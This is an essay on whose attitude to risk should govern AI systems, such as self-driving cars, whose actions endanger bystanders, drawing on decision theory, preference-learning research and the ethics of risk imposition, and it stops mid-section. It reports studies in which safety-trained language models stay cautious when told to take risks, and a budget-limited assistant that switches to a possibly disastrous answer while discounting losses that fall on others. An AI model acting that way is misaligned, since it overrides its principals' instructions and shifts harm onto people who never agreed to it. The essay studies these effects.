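# Whose risk tolerance should govern AI actions that endanger bystanders

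## Principals, bystanders and attitudes to risk

An AI system that acts for a person or an organisation often has to choose between actions with uncertain results. A careful choice may use up its owner's time or money, and a bolder one may endanger somebody else. Engineers can build systems that learn how much risk their owners accept and act on it. This raises few problems when only the owner bears the consequences. When other people may get hurt, somebody has to decide whose attitude to risk the system follows. That question draws on decision theory (the study of rational choice under uncertainty), moral philosophy and law.

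Suppose a self-driving car adapts to its owner, who is usually late. For months she has pressed the accelerator whenever the car hung back, and it now drives much as she does, leaving short gaps and overtaking early. One morning it comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. The oncoming lane would be clear in about twenty seconds, but the car passes at once, with well under a metre to spare. It doesn't hit the cyclist, but it might have if the cyclist had wobbled.

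The case is invented, but at least one carmaker is planning something similar. In July, *特斯拉FSD更懂车主了！马斯克剧透智驾新进展，正个性化学习车主驾驶偏好* (赵, 2026) reported that Elon Musk had promised driving software that remembers how each Tesla owner drives and adapts to that owner's preferences. Tesla had given no release date and had not explained how it would reconcile personal styles with safety rules. A Chinese commentary on the same announcement, 华尔街见闻's *特斯拉FSD新能力曝光*, describes a thin layer of personal preference, including habits such as following distance, on top of a common driving model. The software would learn how the owner wants it to drive within safe bounds, but this description leaves open who sets those bounds.

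### Who chooses, who gains and who may be hurt

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts the people involved in a risky decision into three roles: those who face the risk, those who benefit and those who decide. One person can hold several roles. A solo climber holds all three, which is why most of us leave climbers to their own judgement. Other combinations are ethically troubling, and Hansson's method has the analyst look for them before weighing anything.

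When the car passes the cyclist on the narrow road, its owner gains twenty seconds, while the cyclist gains nothing and may be run over. It is less clear who decided to take that risk. Neither the owner nor the designers chose this particular pass, but the owner's habits shaped it, and the designers chose to let the car learn passing distances from its owner when they could have fixed them for every car. Some authority then allowed the car on the road with that design. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) counts four parties whose relations matter: the AI, its user, its developer and society at large.

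The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts, such as the car's owner or a delivery firm with a fleet of vans. A *bystander* is a person who faces a risk from the system's action but neither directs the system nor agreed to the risk. The cyclist chose to ride on a public road, and people disagree about how much risk she accepted by doing so, but she did not agree to the car being tuned to suit someone else's hurry.

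### What goes into risk tolerance

*Risk tolerance* means how much risk of harm someone accepts for a given gain. It shows in behaviour, as when an owner accepts a certain gap to save a certain amount of time. But several different states of mind would lead an owner to accept the same gap.

She may believe that cyclists hardly ever swerve. If she is wrong, accident statistics could correct the mistake. Or her beliefs may be accurate, and she puts an unusually high value on arriving on time because she will lose her job if she is late again. Or she may judge the probabilities and her own stakes much as anyone would, but give little weight to a stranger's injury. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, reports Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller's argument that if cars have adjustable ethics settings, each driver may pick a "selfish" setting even though everybody would prefer that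 everybody picked a more "altruistic" one. Two drivers could choose different settings even if they agreed about every probability.

A person's *risk attitude* proper is how much weight they give to the worse possible outcomes, holding probabilities and values constant. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two restaurants. Nate and Kate both think a new restaurant is more than twice as good as a mediocre one that takes bookings, and both put their chance of getting into the new one at about 50%. Nate tries the new restaurant, while Kate books the mediocre one. They agree on the probabilities and on how good each dinner would be, so their different choices reflect different risk attitudes.

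People can easily mistake a difference in values for a difference in risk attitude. In one of Thoma's examples, someone takes a sure £100 over a 50% chance of £300, although the gamble is worth £150 on average. The first £100 may matter more to this person than the next £200 would, in which case the value they place on money explains the choice without any special attitude to risk. Thoma reserves the term "pure" risk aversion for caution beyond this, where the person values each further unit as much as the last and still plays safe.

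### Two ways to value a gamble

Decision theorists write these distinctions into formulas. The standard one is *expected utility*. Give each possible outcome a number, its utility, for how good or bad it is. Multiply each utility by the probability of that outcome, and add up the results:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Suppose option A is a certain loss of 10, and option B has a 10% chance of losing 80 and a 90% chance of losing nothing. The expected utility of A is −10, and that of B is 0.1 × (−80) + 0.9 × 0 = −8, so someone who maximises expected utility takes B.

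Many people would rather pay the 10. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rule under which this preference can be rational. The rule adds a *risk function*, r, to the utilities and probabilities of the standard theory (Buchak 2017, *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*). This function sets how much a benefit counts when the chooser will get it only in some of the possible cases.

To compute *risk-weighted expected utility*, line up the outcomes from worst to best. Start with the utility of the worst one, since the chooser will do at least that well whatever happens. Then take each step up to the next outcome, multiply its size by r(the probability of doing at least that well), and add it on. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, slightly simplified, with Pᵢ for the probability of doing at least as well as outcome i:

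REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The function r must satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it must never decrease as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. A curve that lies below that straight line, such as r(p) = p², describes a risk-avoidant person, who gives an uncertain benefit less weight than its probability. A curve that lies above the line describes a risk-inclined person.

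Option B's worst outcome is −80, and the only possible improvement is the step of 80 up to zero, which has a probability of 0.9. With r(p) = p², that step gets a weight of 0.81, so B is worth −80 + 0.81 × 80 = −15.2. Option A is certain, so it is still worth −10 and now ranks above B. Reversing the ranking doesn't take an extreme attitude to risk, since with r(p) = p^k the two options are equal at a k of about 1.27. The same rule applies to Kate's dinner. If going without counts as zero and she squares her probabilities, a half chance of the better table gets a weight of only a quarter, so she will book unless the new restaurant is more than four times as good.

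With more than two outcomes, the calculation adds a term for each further step up in utility. Buchak gives the example of a start-up job that might have a utility of 1, 4, 6 or 7, with probabilities of 20%, 50%, 29% and 1%. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than the 4 of a dull, safe job. The risk-avoidant calculation gives 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.1, so a risk-avoidant person would choose the safe job.

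In the driving example, let A be waiting behind the cyclist, which causes the principal a loss of 10 through delay, and let B be passing, which has a 10% chance of causing the cyclist a harm of 80. (No real overtaking is that dangerous; the large numbers just make the arithmetic easier to follow.) The five drivers below each differ from the risk-avoidant driver in a single respect.

| Driver | Waiting (A) | Passing (B) | Choice |
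|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-avoidant, r(p) = p² | −10 | −15.2 | Waits |
| Risk-neutral, r(p) = p | −10 | −8 | Passes |
| Risk-avoidant, but thinks the chance of harm is 5% | −10 | −7.8 | Passes |
| Risk-avoidant, but counts the cyclist's harm at half | −10 | −7.6 | Passes |
| Risk-avoidant, but minds the delay more | −16 | −15.2 | Passes |

Four of the five drivers pass the cyclist, and to her they look identical, but her possible complaints against them differ. She can correct the third driver with accident figures. She has a moral grievance against the fourth, who treats her injuries as half as bad as they are. She might argue with the fifth about how bad it is to be late. The risk-neutral driver has the facts right and counts her harm in full, so it is much harder to say whether she can object to him, or on what grounds. "The car should follow its owner's risk tolerance" is therefore ambiguous.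 It might mean copying only an attitude on which reasonable people differ, or copying the owner's mistakes and indifference as well.

None of these drivers has an *acceptable-risk limit*, a level of risk above which an action is forbidden whatever its benefits. Suppose a rule forbids any pass with more than a 1% chance of injuring someone. It rules out option B whether the loss from waiting is 10, 16 or 10,000. No risk attitude, however cautious, rules out an option regardless of how bad the alternative is. The most cautious one, which decision theorists call maximin, considers only the worst outcome of each option. It values B at −80, so it would still favor passing if the loss from waiting exceeded 80. A limit also need not reflect anyone's psychology, and an owner, an engineer or a parliament can adopt one.

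Limits on risk come in different units, which causes some confusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, many technical fields use the word to mean the probability of a bad event multiplied by its severity, often the expected number of deaths. A 1975 American study of reactor safety introduced this usage to risk analysis. In this sense, the risk in option B is 8, the same as in a certain loss of 8. Under a limit in those units, a small chance of disaster therefore counts the same as a certain minor harm with the same expected loss. People with different attitudes to risk disagree about whether the two should count the same.

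### How far people differ

Buchak distinguishes coherent attitudes to risk from reasonable ones. An attitude is coherent if the choices it leads to are consistent with one another, and many attitudes meet that standard. A person who never leaves home for fear of a car crash can be coherent, but most of us would call her unreasonable because she gives the worst case so much weight that nothing else affects her choice. Fewer attitudes are reasonable than coherent, though Buchak thinks the reasonable range is still wide, and nobody can say exactly where it ends.

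People differ in how much risk they will accept. In a much-used experiment, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave 175 people, mostly students, ten choices between a safe lottery paying $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one paying $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose over the list from one in ten to certainty. Someone who cared only about the average payout would pick the safe lottery four times and then switch. People who picked it more than four times count as risk averse, and they made up 66% of the sample. When Holt and Laury multiplied the prizes by twenty, the figure was 56% if the prizes were imaginary and 81% if they were paid in cash. Between 6% and 15% of people were risk seeking, depending on the condition.

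So caution is common, and people seem to underestimate their own until the money is real. It is unclear how far this applies to cases involving cyclists, because the subjects were gambling for themselves and the worst that could happen to them was a small prize. Holt and Laury also explain the pattern by the diminishing value of extra money, which in the terms above is a fact about values and may have little to do with risk attitude proper. In *Dealing with Risk*, Comeig, Holt and Jaramillo-Gutiérrez (2015) tried to separate the two. They found that the same people who avoid gambles with a small chance of a low payoff tend to take more risks when there is a small chance of a high one. A single curve like p² would make them wary of both. So it may be a mistake to assume that each principal has one risk attitude that a machine could apply to different kinds of decisions.

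Defenders of expected utility deny that risk attitudes deserve this standing. They argue that the theory's axioms are plainly correct, and that people who depart from it will sometimes turn down free information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey of rival theories, the objection philosophers discuss most is that such people can be inconsistent over time, making a plan and then no longer wanting to carry it out even though nothing unexpected has happened. A more conciliatory reply, which Clatterbuck and colleagues consider and set aside, is that Kate just values reliability more than Nate does, so her caution belongs among her utilities. If the defenders are right, only one attitude to risk is rational, and much of the question about whose should govern disappears, although beliefs, values and concern for others would still be in dispute. A designer cannot avoid the question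 by leaving risk attitudes alone, because, as Thoma points out, the textbook way to build an artificial agent is to have it maximise the expected value of its objectives, which makes it risk neutral.

### The candidate answers

Thoma uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the difficulty of saying whom an artificial agent decides for. The answers conflict once bystanders are at risk.

- **The principal's attitude** should govern, because the system acts in the principal's place and the principal could have taken the same decision by hand.
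- **The bystander's attitude** should govern, because the bystander is the one who may get hurt; where nobody knows what it is, Buchak's principle for choosing on behalf of others would fill the gap with a cautious default.
- **The designer's attitude**, or that of the regulator standing behind the designer, should govern, because whoever writes the software settles at one stroke how thousands of cars will treat thousands of cyclists.
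- **Nobody's personal attitude** should govern, and the system should meet a public standard of care that applies to everyone on the road alike.

These approaches can also be combined. For instance, a public limit might rule out the closest passes for every car, and each car could then choose among the rest based on its owner's habits.

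## How an AI learns its principal's risk attitude, and what the data leave out

A car that adapts to its owner has to learn the owner's attitude to risk from data. Clatterbuck and colleagues group the methods for doing this into imitation, instruction and preference modelling.

Imitation starts from records of what the person did. In its simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, engineers train the system to repeat the person's actions, so a car whose owner always pulled out with 80 metres of clear road would do the same. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the goals and aversions that would explain those actions, and the system uses them to plan in situations its owner never met.

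Instruction is the easiest method for the user, who can tell a language-model assistant to book a table and "be risk averse". The assistant may also pick up hints, such as repeated questions about the worst case. But instruction works only for people who know their own risk attitude and can put it into words, and language models tend to apply instructions more widely than the user meant.

In preference modelling, the system shows the user pairs of options, fits a function that predicts the user's choices, and then chooses actions that score well on it. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a travel assistant that offers two flights. The first has a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and a 60% chance of taking 16. The second has a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and a 60% chance of taking 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so choosing the first suggests that the traveller dislikes uncertainty.

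### Fitting a risk measure to a driver

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people minimise their expected cost, which makes everyone risk neutral by assumption. A driver who hangs back out of caution then looks like one who just dislikes being near other cars. In 2017, Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, dropped this assumption. In their model a driver has in mind a set P of probability distributions over what might happen next. The driver judges each action by its expected cost under whichever distribution in P makes that action look worst:

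ρ(Z) = max { E_q[Z] : q in P }

Here Z is the uncertain cost of the action and ρ is called a *coherent risk measure*. If P contains only the true distribution, the driver is risk neutral. If P contains every possible distribution, the driver considers only the worst case.

Suppose following another car closely brings a penalty of 10 if that car brakes and none otherwise, while hanging back always brings a penalty of 4. The true chance of braking is 30%. A risk-neutral driver compares an expected penalty of 3 with 4 and stays close. A driver whose set includes chances of braking as high as 85% compares 8.5 with 4 and hangs back. The software works backward from the driver's choice, starting with every possible distribution and deleting those that conflict with it. If the driver stays close in this example, the set can't include a chance of braking above 40%, so the software deletes every distribution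 with a higher chance.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on ten people in a driving game. Each player used a joystick to follow a lead car as closely as possible, with a heavy penalty for overrunning it. Every two seconds the lead car switched to a randomly chosen movement. One player dropped back just before each change and then closed up again, while another stayed close behind throughout. With one minute of training data per person, the risk-sensitive model predicted following distance better than a risk-neutral model for eight of the ten players, with errors up to about 30% smaller. For one of the other two, its errors were about twice as large. The inferred set for that player contained nearly every distribution, which may mean that one minute of data was too little.

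The group then moved to a realistic simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) report that the risk-sensitive model predicted following distance better than the risk-neutral model for all ten drivers, by between 2.6% and 22%. The improvement was largest for cautious drivers. One of them kept about six car lengths back on average, while a driver classed as risk neutral kept about three. The two models fitted to the cautious driver had very similar cost functions, so most of the 22% improvement must have come from the risk measure.

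These results show that software can learn something like a risk attitude from very little data, but it's less clear what it has learned. The experimenters did not tell the drivers that the leader would brake 30% of the time. The model that fitted the cautious driver gave braking a probability of roughly 50% to 85%. This driver may have overestimated how often the leader braked, or may have judged the frequency correctly and given the bad case extra weight. The method represents both the same way. Majumdar and colleagues see this as an advantage, because one model covers both dislike of known risks and dislike of unknown odds. But it is a drawback for a designer who wants to copy the owner's attitude and correct the owner's mistakes.

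It is also hard to infer a driver's costs and risk attitude separately. The equations multiply each cost by a probability, so when costs and attitude are both unknown, a driver who hates collisions can look like one who expects them. Majumdar and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment. Once the leader has moved, the driver faces no uncertainty until the leader's next move, so the driver's reactions in that interval depend only on the costs. The software can infer the costs from those reactions, then infer the attitude from the choices the driver made before the leader moved.

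That trick separates what a driver wants from how the driver treats uncertainty, but neither version of the model penalizes harm to other people. The model penalizes things like the gap to the leader, jerky control and, in the simulator, leaving the road. The omission hardly matters in a game, where the leading car has no one in it. On a real road, the model would have to represent the owner's concern for a cyclist, or lack of it, as either a dislike of small gaps or an attitude to risk.

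### How far to trust what people report, do and choose

Each learning method needs a different kind of data, and Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that some kinds are much better than others. They judge each kind by its reliability (whether repeated measurements agree) and validity (whether the data measure risk attitudes at all).

Choices between hypothetical lotteries are the worst evidence of people's risk attitudes, although economists use them often and they suit preference modelling best. People behave more cautiously when they sell a lottery ticket than when they buy one, and they respond to whether the experimenter describes outcomes as gains or losses. This noise would do limited harm if the same people were cautious in every test, but a 2014 review by Holt and Laury, which Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, found that even the ranking of subjects from most to least risk averse changes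 with the method.

Asking people directly how willing they are to take risks works better. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans by Thomas Dohmen and colleagues, answers on a scale from 0 to 10 gave a fairly reliable estimate of people's general tendencies. Questions about particular episodes work less well, because people forget and like to look sensible. Dohmen's group also asked separately about driving, money, health, work and leisure, and found correlations of about 0.5 between these areas. A single underlying trait could account for about 60% of the variation, so an estimate of someone's general tendency can miss that they invest cautiously but drive fast.

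Direct observation avoids the problems of memory and vanity. If a system observes a user's share trades and will later trade for that user, the data closely match the task. But the data may not show which alternatives the user considered, and the system may mistake an accident or a habit for a preference. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest follow-up questions, such as how satisfied the user was with a particular trade. Users may also not want the system to copy them exactly. For example, someone who drives badly when late might not want a self-driving car to do the same.

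Their own proposal is deliberately crude. The system asks the 0-to-10 question and puts the user in one of five classes, from extremely cautious to extremely risk-loving. For international flights, the most cautious class would arrive at the airport six hours early and the most risk-loving one hour early. The system can then adjust within a single area of life, but it does not apply what it learns about flights to decisions about health. Partly for this reason, they expect ready-made risk profiles to work better than trying to copy each user exactly.

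This seems sensible for flights, where the user is the one who misses the plane. But the question about people's willingness to take risks doesn't specify who would suffer. The evidence supporting it is ambiguous in the same way. In Dohmen's survey, both smoking and traffic offences helped to predict a person's risk attitude. Smokers mostly endanger themselves, but a driver with many speeding tickets has also endangered other people, and may not care much about them.

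### Two explanations for one shortcut

Four of the five drivers behind the cyclist passed her, each for a different reason. A car that learns only from what its owner does may be unable to distinguish such reasons, although extra data can help.

Suppose a driver takes a shortcut through a residential street, saving time worth 1 to her. The shortcut brings a small chance of an accident, with an expected loss of 0.2 to her and 2.0 to a bystander. Someone who counted everyone's expected losses in full would stay on the main road, because those losses total 2.2.

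One explanation is that she is risk neutral but gives the bystander's harm only a fraction w of its proper weight. She then takes the shortcut if

1 − 0.2 − 2.0w > 0, which means w < 0.4.

The other is that she counts everyone fully but shrinks all rare losses, including her own, by a factor s. She then takes it if

1 − s(0.2 + 2.0) > 0, which means s < 0.45, approximately.

In Buchak's terms this second driver is risk-inclined. If a single rare accident causes both losses and the risk function is r(p) = p^k, then s is roughly equal to k, so any k below about 0.45 would explain the choice. So would a mixture, such as an s of 0.7 with a w of 0.6, or any other values for which s(0.2 + 2.0w) is less than 1. Recording a thousand trips down the same street wouldn't narrow down the values, because the driver faces the same choice each time.

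A choice in which only the driver is at risk would help. For example, taking an icy mountain road with nobody else on it might save her time worth 1 but carry an expected loss to her of 1.5. A risk-neutral driver would refuse, however little she cares about other people. A driver who shrinks rare losses to 0.4 of their size would count the expected loss as 0.6 and take the road. Once a few solo choices have determined s, her choice about the shortcut through the residential street puts a limit on w.

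Harms that are certain to happen provide a second test. Suppose that driving through a puddle saves time worth 1 and is certain to soak a pedestrian, who loses 2. This loss isn't rare, so the second driver has no reason to shrink it. The table gives each driver's net score for going ahead, with w = 0.3 for the first and s = 0.4 for the second.

| Choice | Careless of others (w = 0.3, s = 1) | Bold about rare losses (w = 1, s = 0.4) |
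|---|---|---|
| Residential shortcut | 0.2, goes | 0.12, goes |
| Icy road, nobody else there | −0.5, refuses | 0.4, goes |
| Puddle, pedestrian soaked | 0.4, goes | −1, refuses |
| Residential shortcut with w reset to 1 | −1.2, refuses | 0.12, goes |

A car that copies either driver will take the residential shortcut. On average, each trip gives the owner a benefit of 1 and causes losses of 2.2, of which 2.0 falls on a bystander who gets nothing in return. It makes little difference to the bystander which driver the car copies.

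The last row matters to a designer who tries to be fair by copying the owner's attitude to risk but not her indifference to others. Resetting w to 1 corrects that indifference, but only if the software has identified it correctly. A model that has no separate term for harm to other people, or that assumes she counts everyone fully, will classify her indifference as willingness to take risks. The designer would then leave it in place as a legitimate attitude to risk. The car would also take her over the icy road, which she would have been too cautious to accept.

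The choices a driver makes alone don't fully reveal her attitude to risk. A driver who thinks accidents are less than half as common as they are will act like the bold driver, alone or in company. To distinguish the two, someone has to ask her what she believes, or show her the accident figures and see whether her driving changes. She may also dread her own injuries more or less than the model assumes, so engineers also need to observe some choices whose outcomes are certain. Finally, the procedure assumes that she treats a rare loss to someone else the same way she treats a rare loss to herself.

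### Whether people choose differently for others

Psychologists have tested a version of that last assumption many times. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, pooled 49 studies in which 7,576 participants made risky choices for themselves or for someone else. They measured the difference with Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages in standard deviations and is positive here when people took more risk for others. Across all the studies, g was 0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.092 to 0.109), so on average there was no difference.

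The overall figure combines opposite tendencies in different areas of life. People took less risk for others than for themselves in medical decisions (g = −0.297) and more in decisions about relationships, such as whether to ask someone out (g = 0.571). All the relationship studies used or adapted the same set of scenarios, so that result may not generalise. Financial decisions showed no overall difference (g = 0.036), but most of them involved trivial sums. People were also more cautious for others when the experimenters described the outcomes as losses (g = −0.264).

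A second meta-analysis, Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), also found only a small average difference between choices people make for themselves and for others. Mayiwar's *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (2025) reports this difference as 0.10 standard deviations, and adds that studies with high-stakes hypothetical scenarios had found differences of 0.66 to 0.78 in the opposite direction. Mayiwar ran four preregistered experiments in which 1,337 people in Norway, including financial advisers and leaders at a hospital, chose between a safe and a risky option in pensions, layoffs or pay, either for themselves or for a client or colleague. The experiments found no consistent difference. They were big enough to detect the large differences from the earlier high-stakes studies, but could easily have missed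 one of 0.10.

Individuals may take different risks for others than for themselves even when the average difference is near zero. *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* describes an experiment with real recipients in which risk-averse participants took more risk for a stranger than for themselves, while risk-seeking participants took less. These shifts would tend to cancel out in an average, and they did not occur when the recipient was a friend. How people learn the odds may also matter. In *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) found that participants chose more cautiously for others than for themselves when they learned the odds by experience, as drivers do, but not when they also had a description of the odds.

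So a car that learned its owner's attitude to risk from choices that affected only her could easily get her attitude to endangering strangers wrong, and nobody can say in advance in which direction. A more basic problem is that in nearly all of this research, the other person receives the whole result of the gamble, good or bad. The doctor's patient may die from the treatment but may also recover because of it. The bystander in the residential street faces only the bad outcome, while the driver gets the benefit. People who choose carefully for a stranger may be much less careful when a risk to the stranger saves them time, and the meta-analyses don't measure this.

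### Attitudes that come from training or circumstances

A language model has tendencies of its own before any user gives it instructions, so even perfect data about the principal would not guarantee a system with the principal's attitude. In *AI as Decision-Maker* (2025), Ouyang, Yun and Zheng measured these tendencies in 50 models with five tasks from behavioural economics and finance, running each task 100 times per model. In one task, the model has $10 and may bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the amount. Each dollar bet gains about 15 cents on average, so a risk-neutral player would bet everything. Some models did, while others bet little or nothing. Each model was fairly consistent across tasks and stakes, but models from the same family could differ sharply.

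Models with higher safety or ethics ratings tended to be more risk averse. To test whether one caused the other, Ouyang and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4o and versions of LLaMA and Qwen, extra training to be harmless, helpful and honest. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by between 2% and 8%. The caution persisted when the researchers told the models to be risk-loving. So a bold user may get a cautious assistant despite instructing it to take risks, and a software update may change an assistant's risk attitude without anyone choosing that.

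All five models belong to earlier generations, and the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones. This sort of caution also does not necessarily protect bystanders. In the tasks, the model gains, loses or invests money, and nobody else could be hurt. A model that refuses to gamble $10 might still accept a danger to a stranger if it gives that danger too little weight.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows that a system's operating conditions can also shift its behaviour. The paper studies agents that have a budget and must stop when it runs out. The designer asks such an agent only to maximise its expected total reward, which sounds risk neutral. But the budget gives the agent a reason to be cautious, because it loses all its future rewards if it goes bust, and a reason to gamble when the budget is low,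 because it can't lose more than it has.

Their worked example is an assistant that answers questions for a human with limited patience. A satisfied human is worth 10 to the assistant, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The assistant can do one of three things:

- ask for more detail, which leaves the human neutral for certain and is worth 1;
- give a moderate answer, which satisfies the human with a probability of 90% and dissatisfies them otherwise, for an expected value of 7;
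- give an extremely detailed answer, which satisfies the human with a probability of 95% and makes them very dissatisfied otherwise, for an expected value of 4.5.

A risk-neutral assistant gives the moderate answer. Now suppose that only one round is left and the human's remaining goodwill, which serves as the budget, is 10. The assistant then counts any loss greater than 10 as 10. The moderate answer scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and the detailed one scores 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, so the assistant switches to the answer that may end in disaster, though neither the user nor the designer asked for this.

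The real loss is still 100, and the 90 that drops out of the calculation falls on someone else. Jarne Ornia and colleagues focus mainly on principals, such as an owner who remains liable for a bankrupt trading agent's debts. The same cut-off could leave most of a bystander's injury out of the calculation, even if the system's designer had counted that injury in full.

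## When it is permissible to put another person at risk

Nearly everything people do puts somebody else at risk. A driver might hit a child, and a man frying eggs might burn down the flat next door. If everyone has a right not to be put at risk, and nobody may ever override a right, then nobody may drive or fry eggs without the agreement of everyone nearby. Philosophers call this the *problem of paralysis*.

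Almost everyone believes that putting a person at risk can wrong them even if no harm results. Suppose a man creeps into his housemate's room, plays Russian roulette on her while she sleeps, hears a click and leaves. She never finds out. If people had a right against harm but none against risk, she would have no complaint against him.

A theory of risk has to rule out playing Russian roulette on someone while allowing people to drive to work, and probability alone can't separate the two. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) observes that mines and railways can endanger a passer-by as much as compulsory Russian roulette would if the gun had enough chambers. A society might still allow the railway and forbid the game, because only the railway is valuable enough to justify the risk.

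### Whether a risk that comes to nothing is a harm

One explanation of why the roulette is wrong is that the risk was itself a harm. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* calls a risk *pure* when the harm never happens and the person exposed never knows about the danger. It argues against Claire Finkelstein, John Oberdiek and Adriana Placani, who think that pure risks can be harmful. Finkelstein holds that exposure to risk lowers a person's welfare. Placani makes a narrower claim about people who deliberately endanger someone who hasn't agreed. Oberdiek compares a risk to a trap that somebody lays across another person's path. Even if she never walks that way, she has one fewer safe path, and he thinks an autonomous life needs a range of safe options.

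The comparison fits some cases better than others. A pedestrian who gives up a crossing because cars come too close there has lost an option. The sleeping housemate wasn't choosing between paths, and because the chamber was empty, none of them held a trap. Stephen Perry, who denies that risk is harm, makes a similar argument. If the bullet's position was already settled when the man pulled the trigger, "one chance in six" describes only what someone in the room could have known, and the risk didn't make the housemate's life go any worse.

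Perry seems right about harm, but people can wrong each other without harming each other. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), writing about the ethical risks of AI systems, give the example of a reckless driver who hits nothing. It is harder to explain why such driving is wrong when it causes no harm. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that a person's duty depends on the actual facts, which are known only afterwards. Oberdiek would ask instead how a reasonable person in the agent's position would have seen the risk. A reviewer of his book in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, finds this a persuasive middle way between the facts and the agent's own beliefs. The cyclist on the narrow road happened not to wobble, so on Thomson's view she apparently has no complaint about the pass. She would have one on Oberdiek's view if a reasonable person with the information available to the car would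 have held back.

Whether a pure risk is a harm also affects who can claim a loss. Suppose a fleet of self-driving taxis gives each of ten million pedestrians a one-in-a-million chance of death over a year. If a pure risk is a harm, the operator has harmed ten million people. If it is at most a wrong, the operator may owe all of them a justification, but only those who die or get hurt have suffered a loss that somebody should compensate.

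### Rights with a price

Nozick thinks of rights as a boundary around each person and asks how small a chance of crossing it can be and still violate that person's rights. One answer is to multiply the harm by its probability and set a limit on the product. But in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. If even the smallest certain harm counts, it's hard to see why an equally small expected harm shouldn't. Nozick admitted that nobody had found a principled place to set the limit.

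Nozick considered three ways people might treat a risky act: forbid it, allow it if the agent compensates whoever gets hurt, or allow it if the agent compensates everyone exposed. Suppose the taxi fleet endangers ten million pedestrians, each of whom would accept the risk for £3, and the operator would pay £3 million for a death. Compensating everyone costs £30 million, in ten million payments, while compensating only for deaths costs the same on average, in about ten payments. Nozick thinks paying everyone is fairer but enormously cumbersome. He also shows how paying for deaths can turn into paying everyone, since each pedestrian could sell the right to the £3 million in advance to a company that would pay up to £3 for it.

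The £3 price depends on the pedestrians' own attitudes to risk. A cautious pedestrian might want £10 and a bold one 50p. The harder problem is that money paid after a death never reaches the person who died. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues that it is wrong to risk a harm greater than anyone could realistically repair. Taken strictly, that rule would bring paralysis back, because every car journey carries some risk of death.

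McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, avoids paralysis by denying that rights are absolute. For example, if a man suddenly needs a little of some drug to save his life, and his neighbour, who is away on holiday, has plenty, he may take it, but he owes her compensation afterwards. The debt would make little sense if she had no right to the drug, so he has permissibly infringed her right. He would not be permitted to take it for a little pleasure, or if she needed it to stay alive. Following Thomson, McCarthy concludes that whether someone may infringe a right depends on how much good the infringement does and how heavily it burdens the right-holder.

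For risks, McCarthy measures the burden by the expected harm. An ordinary errand justifies the tiny risk from careful driving. Speeding needs a better reason, such as getting a critically injured person to hospital, and in normal circumstances nothing would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation. Other people may therefore drive even though the sleeping housemate keeps her right.

McCarthy compares two ways a man might, for pleasure, expose Jones to a one-in-a-million chance of death. He could drive in the country every Sunday, past Jones's home, or he could aim a gun with a million chambers and a single bullet at Jones and pull the trigger. He would enjoy both equally, so the benefit and the burden are the same, yet many people would allow only the drive. McCarthy replies that the man's intentions may make the difference, and that a theory of rights can take them into account.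 That reply is less useful for a car that has picked up its owner's habit of passing close, since nobody intended any particular pass.

Compensation causes more trouble. If infringing a right against risk creates a debt, as in the drug case, then every driver owes compensation to everyone on the pavement, which leads again to Nozick's ten million payments. One way to avoid this is to recognise a right only against high risks. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* introduces this proposal with Thomson's example of someone who, by making toast, exposes another person to a chance of dying in a fire. The chance is perhaps one in billions, and nobody has a right that others refrain from making toast.

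But if a right against risk applies only above a threshold, people can avoid violating it by spreading the risk more thinly, even when this kills more people. *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, a description of a Stockholm University research project, credits this objection to Dennis McKerlie. Suppose the taxi operator can choose between two designs. The first exposes fifty people to a 10% chance of death, so that five die on average. The second exposes ten million people to a one-in-a-million chance, so that ten die on average. Only the first design would violate anyone's rights, even though it would kill fewer people on average.

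### Consent, given or imagined

A passenger who gets into a self-driving taxi has agreed to its risks, which mostly settles whether it is permissible to put her at risk. Pedestrians have not agreed. If one in a thousand of ten million pedestrians refused, the cars would have to avoid ten thousand people whom they couldn't tell apart from the rest. A rule that required everyone's actual consent would therefore let any one pedestrian keep the whole fleet off the road.

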